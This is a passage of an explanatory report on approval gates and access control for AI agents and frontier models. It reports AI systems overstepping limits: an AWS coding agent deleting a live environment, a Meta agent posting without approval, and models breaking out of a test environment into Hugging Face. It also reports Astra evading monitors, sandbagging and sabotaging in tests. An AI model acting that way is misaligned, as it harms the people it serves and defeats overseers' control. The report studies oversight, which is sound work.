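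In an emergency, the retailer might let two people on the on-call list jointly open a read-only account for two hours. The system would immediately notify the security chief, log everything the account does and automatically remove it when the time is up. Someone who wasn't involved would review the case on the next working day. Fewer or more junior people than usual approve the access, but it is still restricted, temporary and logged. Without a time limit, emergency access can become a permanent way around the gate.

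Emergency access should normally go to people, not agents. Staff can answer customers for an afternoon if the support agent loses its database access, and an attacker could invent an emergency to persuade someone to restore it. Staff on duty can still take access away in serious cases, as the retailer's severity ladder already allows. The retailer should count how often people use the emergency procedure. If a fifth of all access came through it, the ordinary route would probably be too slow.

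### Access that never passes through the gate

A developer may connect a new model to customer data through a personal account without requesting approval. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) calls this "shadow AI" and describes developers who reach models through personal or team keys, and prototypes that become part of live products without a security review. A register of approved systems will therefore be incomplete, and an approval gate that only covers submitted requests won't block this access.

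Bandara and colleagues propose finding such systems from the data they produce. Many engineering teams already use monitoring services that record which model an application called and what triggered the call. Software can search those records and add unknown systems to the inventory. This would work well for a prototype connected to the company's monitoring, but it would miss an employee who pastes customer emails into a chatbot on a personal phone. Network logs and expense claims can reveal some other cases, but not all.

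Shared keys are easier to deal with, because the retailer controls the database they open. It can set the database to accept only short-lived credentials from the identity system. Every old key then stops working, including any the retailer didn't know about. The retailer should first find out which programs use those keys, because cutting them off could shut down its warehouse. Database administrators may still be able to create accounts directly, so the retailer should compare accounts with approval records daily and raise an alert about any account without an approval.

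The retailer can't do the same with an outside chatbot, since it doesn't control the service. It can restrict who exports customer data and block some services on company computers, but an employee with a legitimate reason to read a record can always retype it into the chatbot. People are less likely to do this if they have a suitable approved tool. Fisher and Galluzzo similarly argue that the secure option has to be the easy one for consumers who share passwords with agents. If a harmless request takes three weeks to approve, the retailer should expect its staff to find another way.

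## What did the incidents at Amazon and Meta show about approval rules?

An approval gate for an AI agent is of little use if the agent can act with someone else's permissions. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let an AI coding agent work on a live system with the engineer's permissions, and a service went down. In March 2026, bad advice from AI tools contributed to an outage of Amazon's online shop and a data exposure at Meta. The agents' permissions hardly mattered in the two March incidents, because a person followed the advice and made the change.

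### The Cost Explorer outage

The December outage lasted 13 hours and affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on AWS. Four people familiar with the matter, cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also said that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although AWS would normally require one.

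Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the disruption was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. The region was one of two in mainland China, according to the company's statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Corey Quinn (2026) disputes this account in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writing that Cost Explorer went down across AWS's whole mainland China operation.

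Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about where a second incident happened. Employees linked it to an older tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that the incident affected AWS was "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". But Kiro's request goes to the person who gave it the task, so it can't replace a second person's approval. It is also unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had set Kiro to work without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had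 let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was checking each step.

After the outage, Amazon trained staff and required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder argues that adding these safeguards casts doubt on the claim of user error. That seems a little unfair, since a second reviewer is also a standard protection against human mistakes.

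### Inherited permissions

Amazon said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. A person with the same role could indeed have deleted the same environment, but a permission that is fairly safe with an experienced engineer can be dangerous with an agent, for reasons Amazon gives in its own security advice.

In April 2026, AWS warned customers that developers often let agents use credentials with broad permissions. An administrator may be able to delete any file in the company's storage, but this is usually safe because the administrator knows which files matter. An agent with the same credentials lacks that judgement and can make thousands of requests in seconds. AWS therefore tells customers to assume that an agent could use every permission it has, and to decide how much damage they could accept if it did. By that standard, the December outage was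 a failure of access control, and using an agent made that failure more likely to cause harm, so "user error" and "AI error" are not entirely separate explanations.

AWS describes several ways to give an agent less power than its operator. A company can create a separate role for agents, but developers choose the role in a settings file and may pick their own instead. The security team can also attach a permission boundary to a role, which limits the agent to actions that both the role and the boundary allow. If the role allows reading, changing and deleting, but the boundary allows only reading and changing, the agent can't delete anything.

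A third method lets the agent share its operator's role but marks the agent's requests. Many agents reach AWS through servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. When AWS runs the server, it marks each request in a way the agent can't forge. In March 2026, AWS published a sample policy that lets agents read stored files but denies any marked request to delete them. The operator can still delete files directly.

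The weakness is that many coding agents can also type commands as a person would, without going through such a server. The table shows what would happen to a deletion request at a company with both a policy against marked deletions and a boundary on its agent role.

| Sender | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Command line | Allowed |
| Agent using the engineer's role | AWS-run server | Denied, because the request is marked |
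| Agent using the engineer's role | Command line | Allowed, because nothing distinguishes it from the engineer's request |
| Agent using its own role | Either | Denied, because the boundary excludes deletion |

The separate role is the safer choice, provided the agent can't find the engineer's credentials on the same computer.

### The retail outages of March 2026

The outages in March affected Amazon's shopping site and had no connection with AWS. Four high-severity incidents occurred in one week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, which cites the Financial Times. NDTV relayed details of two of them from internal documents that Business Insider had obtained:

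- On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The site produced about 1.6 million errors and lost 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the causes.
- On 5 March, the site lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours.

On 10 March, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, called engineers to a meeting about the outages. That day, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in a "trend of incidents". The article also reported that, under a new rule in the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Fortune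 (2026) reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

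Documents that Business Insider obtained describe new approval requirements for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers. For 90 days, engineers changing any of these systems had to get two people to review their work, record the change in an internal approval tool and pass automated checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes these rules alongside Amazon's statement that junior engineers don't need senior sign-off for every AI-assisted change.

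Both accounts could be true if the new reviews applied to every change to a critical system, whether or not the engineer had used AI. Amazon could then truthfully deny having a rule aimed at AI. Alternatively, the briefing note may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped, or the newspaper may have misread the note. There is not enough evidence to present the sign-off rule as an established fact, although Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* does.

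### Meta's Sev 1 incident

The Information first reported the Meta incident in March 2026, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could reach systems containing sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level. The label means something different at Amazon, where Sev 1 is the most severe classification, according to Roytburg.

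Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". It also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made data public. These statements are reassuring, but they don't rule out the possibility that unauthorised employees saw the data.

Accounts differ on what the agent did. According to Futurism, a Meta spokesperson stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself and that the employee interacting with it knew it was a bot. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, describes an internal agent that proposed harmful steps in response to a routine query, but does not mention the unauthorised post. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* states that the agent "acted without approval, leading to unauthorized exposure". A reader could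 easily conclude that the agent itself had opened the data to other employees.

The Information's version is probably the most reliable, because its reporter saw the incident report. It is also consistent with Meta's statement. The agent posted the answer without approval, but a person made the change that exposed the data.

### Which gates would have stopped the harm?

The answers below are inferences, since neither company has published a full account of the changes involved.

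| Incident | Gate | Where it would sit | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December | A second person approves any deletion in a live system | Between the agent's request and the system that carries it out | Very probably |
| Amazon's shop, 2 March | A second engineer reviews changes to critical systems | In the software that deploys changes | Possibly, if the reviewer spotted the bad advice |
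| Amazon's shop, 5 March | Software refuses any change without a recorded approval | In the software that deploys changes | Yes for the change as submitted, though a reviewer might have approved it |
| Meta, March | The data's owner approves any change that gives more people access | In the software that controls access to the data | Probably, if the owner could see who would gain access |

Whether peer review would have helped in the Cost Explorer incident depends on what the reviewer was asked to approve. Amazon's new rule requires peer review for "production access", but The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague approving an engineer's access to fix a small fault might not know that an agent would later delete the environment, but would probably have questioned a request to delete a live service. Blocking agents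 from deleting anything would have been more reliable still, though a person would then have to carry out any legitimate rebuild.

The 5 March outage is the best evidence that a written rule isn't enough. Amazon already had a formal approval process, but someone deployed the change without going through it. Treadwell's document traced some of the failures to two-person authorisation that was "either lacking or bypassed", according to Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*. Adding a second reviewer would not have helped much if engineers could still skip the process.

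The disputed sign-off rule would have been a poor way to prevent these outages even if Amazon had introduced it. The 5 March outage accounted for about 98% of the lost orders in the two reported cases, and none of the reports attributes it to AI. The rule might also have missed the case in which an engineer followed an AI tool's advice. If the engineer read the advice and wrote the change by hand, the deployment software could not have detected that AI was involved, and the engineer might not have considered the change AI-assisted. A gate based on Tier-1 status is much easier to enforce because software can identify which system a change affects.

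Review might not have caught the outdated wiki advice, because the second engineer might have relied on the same page. Corey Quinn adds that peer review depends on experienced engineers, and Amazon has been laying off staff by the thousand. Amazon's own explanation suggests another remedy, which is to limit how far an error can spread. The company acknowledged that its systems had allowed one team's error to have "broader impact than it should have", and Treadwell's document similarly described updates that spread too widely because controls were missing. If Amazon released each change to a small share of customers first, it would lose far fewer orders to a mistake that two reviewers had missed.

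At Meta, restricting the agent's access to data would not have prevented the exposure, because the agent didn't use that access to cause it. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, says in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". He calls this a fundamentally different threat from the one most organisations plan for. But employees followed bad advice from colleagues and old web pages long before AI agents existed, and a company that lets one person open sensitive data to many others is vulnerable to bad advice from any of these sources.

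Meta could also have required the engineer to approve the agent's answer before it went on the forum. This would have stopped the agent from posting without permission, but it might not have prevented the harm, because the engineer had asked for the analysis and might well have posted it anyway without noticing the error. If Knowles's version is right and the employee only queried an agent, there was no forum post to approve. The agent's answer already had a warning label, and that was not enough either.

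The gate on the data itself would have worked in either version, because it doesn't depend on where the advice came from. Before a change takes effect, software could compare how many people can read the data now with how many could read it afterwards, and hold any increase until the data's owner approved it. An employee following good advice would face the same delay, so Meta would need to limit the check to sensitive data.

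## How do AI developers close and reopen access to risky models?

The retailer can take one permission away from its support agent and keep the agent running, but a developer whose new model turns out to be dangerous may have to restrict the whole model, even for its own researchers, who need access to find out how dangerous it is. Developers plan for such decisions with capability thresholds. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI suspended some of its work with two models and later resumed it. Critics argued that OpenAI's own rules required it to pause two other models.

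### OpenAI's capability tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for hacking ability. The highest involves zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give about as much help as public sources, or practical help with attacks that use known methods |
| 2 | Let a small organisation attack on a much larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets |
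| 3 | Without human help, build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal |

Tiers 2 and 3 closely match "High" and "Critical", the two thresholds in OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI has also promised to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified those safeguards.

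To assign a model to a risk tier, OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each test has a preset threshold score that suggests the model may have reached the next tier. A score below the threshold can help rule that out, but a score above it doesn't prove the model has reached that tier, because the tests only approximate real attacks. OpenAI may then bring in human red teams and outside evaluators. It also treats each result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

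OpenAI may be unable for a while to confirm or rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. In such cases, it has treated the model as if it had. If that turns out to be wrong, the company loses some time and money on unnecessary security, but the opposite mistake could leave a dangerous model poorly guarded. OpenAI gives this as an example of its caution, not as a rule it must always follow.

### Who accepts the residual risk?

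OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, then either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research. It also reviews a report on the safeguards, which covers the ways severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision. In risk register terms, the chief executive is the risk owner and the group is an adviser, so the group's approval isn't a required gate.

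When OpenAI accepts a residual risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. Those conditions are similar to the retest trigger in the retailer's register. But without a published limit on the probability of severe harm, outsiders have nothing to compare the decision with.

### The dispute over "Critical"

In late July, after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, several AI safety experts told Nolan that the models involved seemed to have reached the Critical threshold. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The *Preparedness Framework* sets two conditions for Critical, and a model needs to meet only one:

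- Working without human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Starting from nothing more than a general goal, it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from beginning to end.

Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought that a plain reading covered the breach, because the models had worked alone over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and chained several zero-day exploits. But Johnson also noted that the phrase "of all severity levels" might require a more serious exploit, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. It is also unclear whether the breach satisfies the word "many", since the models broke out of one company's network and into another's.

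The second condition is harder for OpenAI to dispute, because it doesn't mention severity or the number of systems. The models' goal was to solve a security test, and they chose Hugging Face as a target themselves. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target, that the attack wasn't novel, or that a test telling models to exploit software gives them more than a general goal. The framework doesn't define "hardened" or "novel", so its text alone can't settle whether the condition was met.

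OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High but did not explain how the breach had affected that assessment. The research model apparently never received a Critical rating either, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names a different model, Astra, as the first to receive one.

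A Critical rating would have made little difference to the research model, which OpenAI had already shut down, but it might have mattered for other models of similar ability. If OpenAI had applied its own cautious practice in July, it would have had to rule out the Critical threshold for models that had just broken into a real company, which is stronger evidence than a test score.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cyber rating. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project accused the company of skipping required safeguards against a model that deceives or sabotages its developer. OpenAI rejected this reading of its framework but called the wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. Both sides could cite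 the same row of the framework's table, which includes that phrase in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards.

### The pauses in work on Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It based this on a few days of internal test results and on expert assessments. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

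By then OpenAI had already paused some training because of the Hugging Face breach, so several restrictions overlapped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the later announcement in September allow a rough reconstruction:

| Work affected | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The breach | Until OpenAI had checked each one |
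| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | The breach | Two weeks |
| Large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Stricter safety and security standards for training | Until 28 August for the main run |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | The possible Critical rating | From 7 August until each workload complied |

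On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called the pause the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. Smaller-scale training and product work continued throughout. Taken literally, OpenAI's promise to halt "further development" would require all development of Astra to stop. But OpenAI could reply that the promise applies only until it has specified the necessary safeguards, and that it allowed only work that met them.

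The 2025 framework lists security practices for High models but none for Critical ones, so OpenAI seems to have been writing the Critical standard while deciding which work complied with it. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

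OpenAI's evidence became stronger during August. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A model may have seen the answers to such a test during training, so OpenAI built a new one from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

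In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. This is close to the kind of exploit Johnson thought the threshold might require. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical. If the browser and the operating system were its main examples, OpenAI interpreted "many" systems fairly loosely, which was the cautious choice.

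### From the Critical rating to release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating and 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the internal steps required before release. OpenAI encrypted the model's saved versions and tightened access to them. It monitored all Astra work that involved tools and paged people who could stop it. New versions had to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model respects its limits, before staff could use them. OpenAI then initially restricted their use before offering them more widely as coding agents.

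The published results supported release. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face breach, giving each model very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

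Finding zero failures is more reassuring if there were many tests and Astra didn't recognise them as tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, because the model has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes went undetected while carrying out sabotage tasks.

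These findings matter for the whole system of thresholds because a model that hides its ability could score below them. OpenAI replies that the findings come mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions. This is fair, but monitoring was one of the conditions for resuming work on Astra, and monitoring is weaker on Astra than on the previous model. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the second of three tiers for loss of control includes the ability to "reliably evade detection". Evading detection "sometimes" falls short of that wording, but OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and gives no rate that separates "sometimes" from "reliably".

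OpenAI first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to extend them to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also monitors Astra's use of tools outside the company. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks that another company's software runs through OpenAI's programming interface stop without that option.

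### The long-running model

OpenAI had closed and partly reopened access to another model earlier in the year. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the general-purpose model, which can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff had limited, monitored access to it.

Where earlier models had given up, this one often kept trying, and it sometimes found ways around the restrictions on its work. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, because they suited models that worked on shorter tasks. The company paused internal access and made several changes:

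1. It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations.
2. It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, which its models had done poorly.
3. It added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action separately, and that can pause the work.
4. It made it easier for users to inspect a session and see what the monitor had done.
5. It replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place.

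The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions in the replays, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access under continued monitoring and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

A replay is a reasonable test of a repair, but the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so a replay without a failure may mean only that the model acted differently that time. Replays also cover only the failures that OpenAI already knew about. Limited access partly makes up for this, because an unknown failure would put fewer sessions at risk. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say who approved the model's return or what would justify wider access.

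OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the day its responders found the Hugging Face credentials. The company had left these safeguards off during the test that led to the breach, so the protections that applied when staff used a model did not apply when the company tested one, although testing gave the models at least as much opportunity to cause harm.

### Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic has mainly restricted who may use its models. In April 2026, it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's abilities had increased so much. A limited set of partners could use it for defensive security work through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds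 necessary* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, and Willison, an independent developer, agreed with the restriction.

Limiting a model's release to selected partners lets defenders repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. This works only until another developer releases a comparable model, and it relies on every partner to protect its own access.

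By September, Anthropic had divided access differently, through two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Fable was generally available but declined high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passed them to other Claude models, while Mythos was for organisations vetted by Anthropic. Mythos Preview stayed with the Glasswing partners.

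Anthropic's restriction covered the whole model in April but only particular uses by September. Far more people could use the newer model for ordinary work, but a jailbreak of Fable could expose abilities that Anthropic had reserved for approved organisations. OpenAI has accepted the same trade-off with Astra and Daybreak Blue.

The two companies disagree more about pausing. Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is hard to accept without qualification, because Anthropic's models have also got out of test environments. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, citing the problem of one developer pausing while others carry on.

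### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each write and interpret their own thresholds, and can change them later. Critics see this as the system's basic weakness, and events in 2026 support their view. OpenAI relied on its own interpretation of its rules in February and left questions about them unanswered in July. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and OpenAI began to rewrite its framework just as a model reached the top threshold.

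Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many developers used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Most did not describe a senior executive in charge of risk. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The people who apply the thresholds can change too. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this but confirms that separate leaders cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. This arrangement may put the assessors closer to the engineers who can act on their findings, but it may also expose them to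 more pressure to ship products.

Developers reply that nobody can write a complete set of tests in advance. The long-running model supports this, because the old tests had missed its failures. But this is a reason to revise the tests, and it doesn't explain why a developer should be free to weaken the consequences of failing them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses this concern by requiring the company to publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days.

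Competition is another reason developers give for keeping their discretion. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Even under these conditions, OpenAI's safeguards can still drift towards those of its least careful competitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that developers and countries need tools to coordinate how fast they proceed, which would reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

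The best reply is that OpenAI did delay an important model and add monitoring that, by its own estimate, raises the computing cost of the monitored work by about 20%. A developer's own threshold can evidently influence an expensive decision. But Astra reached that threshold only weeks after a public scandal, so we can infer little from this case about what OpenAI would have done without public scrutiny.

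California law adds some outside pressure. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under this law, but its explicit promise to halt development is in the separate *Preparedness Framework*. The company's strictest commitment may therefore have the least legal force. The fines may also encourage developers to promise less.

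None of this gives an outsider the power to approve a model. OpenAI told the White House about Astra but did not need its permission, and the outside testers it consults provide evidence but have no veto. Campos and colleagues would have regulators set the limits on risk to the public. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A power to stop a dangerous model would be useful in an emergency, but it would not require developers to get approval first.

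An approval requirement that applied only to public releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model involved. An outside body would have needed a say in internal tests, or at least in the rating that determines which safeguards those tests require. The body would need access to unreleased models and enough expert staff to decide quickly, since OpenAI took only a few days to go from Astra's first worrying results to new restrictions.

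## Do approval gates reduce harm, and at what cost?

Nobody appears to have published a study measuring whether approval gates for AI access reduce harm. Such a study would have to compare similar organisations with and without a gate, or one organisation before and after introducing one, and count disclosures, unauthorised actions and days of delay. The incidents at Amazon and Meta suggest where a gate might have helped, but they can't show how often gates work, because prevented incidents seldom make the news.

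The closest evidence concerns outside boards that approve software changes and users who approve an AI agent's individual actions. The best of it comes from experiments, where researchers control the conditions people face. Comparisons of the same people over time are weaker because other things change too, and surveys depend on what people notice and will admit. Much of the argument against slow approval is opinion.

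### Boards that approve software changes

Many companies require a change advisory board, a committee from outside the development team, to approve significant changes to live software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) is the best-known test of this practice. DORA, a research group now part of Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people, most of whom worked in technology. It asked how often their teams released software, how long finished code took to reach users, how quickly the team restored service after a failure, and what share of changes caused failures.

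In DORA's survey, respondents whose organisations required approval from a board or senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Teams in that group typically took one to six months to get finished code to users, and 46–60% of their changes failed, compared with 0–15% in the other groups. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. Its data instead supported the view that slow approval leads teams to release changes in large, riskier batches.

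DORA's survey took place at one point in time, so it can't establish whether approval boards cause poor performance. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after failed releases, which would produce the same pattern. DORA recruited respondents through email lists, social media and its contacts, so the sample probably leans towards teams that already favour faster methods. The link between change approvals and delivery performance met a less strict threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05) than most links in DORA's model (p < 0.001).

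The 2018 book *Accelerate*, which drew on earlier rounds of this research, called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. That may be fair about speed, but the book found no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate, so it gives no reason to think boards caused more failures.

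*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, used financial firms' records to analyse over a million changes they made in 2019. Review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

Major changes may be more complex, and might have failed even more often without board review. Teams may also repair a weak proposal before the board sees it, so a high approval rate doesn't prove the board is useless. The FCA found that firms had proportionally fewer incidents when their governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports no link between sending every change to a board and failure rates or availability, but it links effective change management to much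 better availability.

More approvals seem to slow work down. Fleming's *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* reports that, in a survey of financial organisations, those with one approval had median delivery scores three times as high as those with six. Committees from several departments did worst, while adding the team's own manager to the chain helped. The scores measure speed rather than harm, and Fleming works for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software.

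### What carries over to AI access

These results are years old or concern ordinary software, and their measure of failure is a poor fit for AI access. DORA counted changes that degraded a service, so the launch of the retailer's support agent would count as a success if the agent answered every email promptly but disclosed customers' addresses. Engineers can usually end an outage by undoing the change, but nobody can undo a disclosure, so a gate on customer data may justify more delay than a gate on a website update.

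The effect of delay on request size probably carries over better. If Helen Marsh took a month to answer each request, the agent's engineer would have good reason to make one request for access to all customer records instead of several requests for narrow permissions. The approver's distance from the work matters too. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far from a change may not understand its implications.

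DORA still recommends that someone other than the author review each change, with automated checks and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. Respondents who understood their organisation's approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, which suggests that a clear gate may hinder teams less than a confusing one.

### People who approve agents' actions

When a coding agent asks permission to run a command, its user acts as a small approval gate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well this works. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

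The testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, an improvement of about half a percentage point over the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, the counterpart of alert fatigue, although the people who reached 50 requests may simply have been those who clicked through them fastest.

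The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they may have cared less than they would at work. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its classifier would have blocked in the experiment. It used the results to justify making that classifier the default in its product. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. But users mostly chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

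People did much better in an independently funded experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The experiment had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

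| Who decides | Unwanted actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
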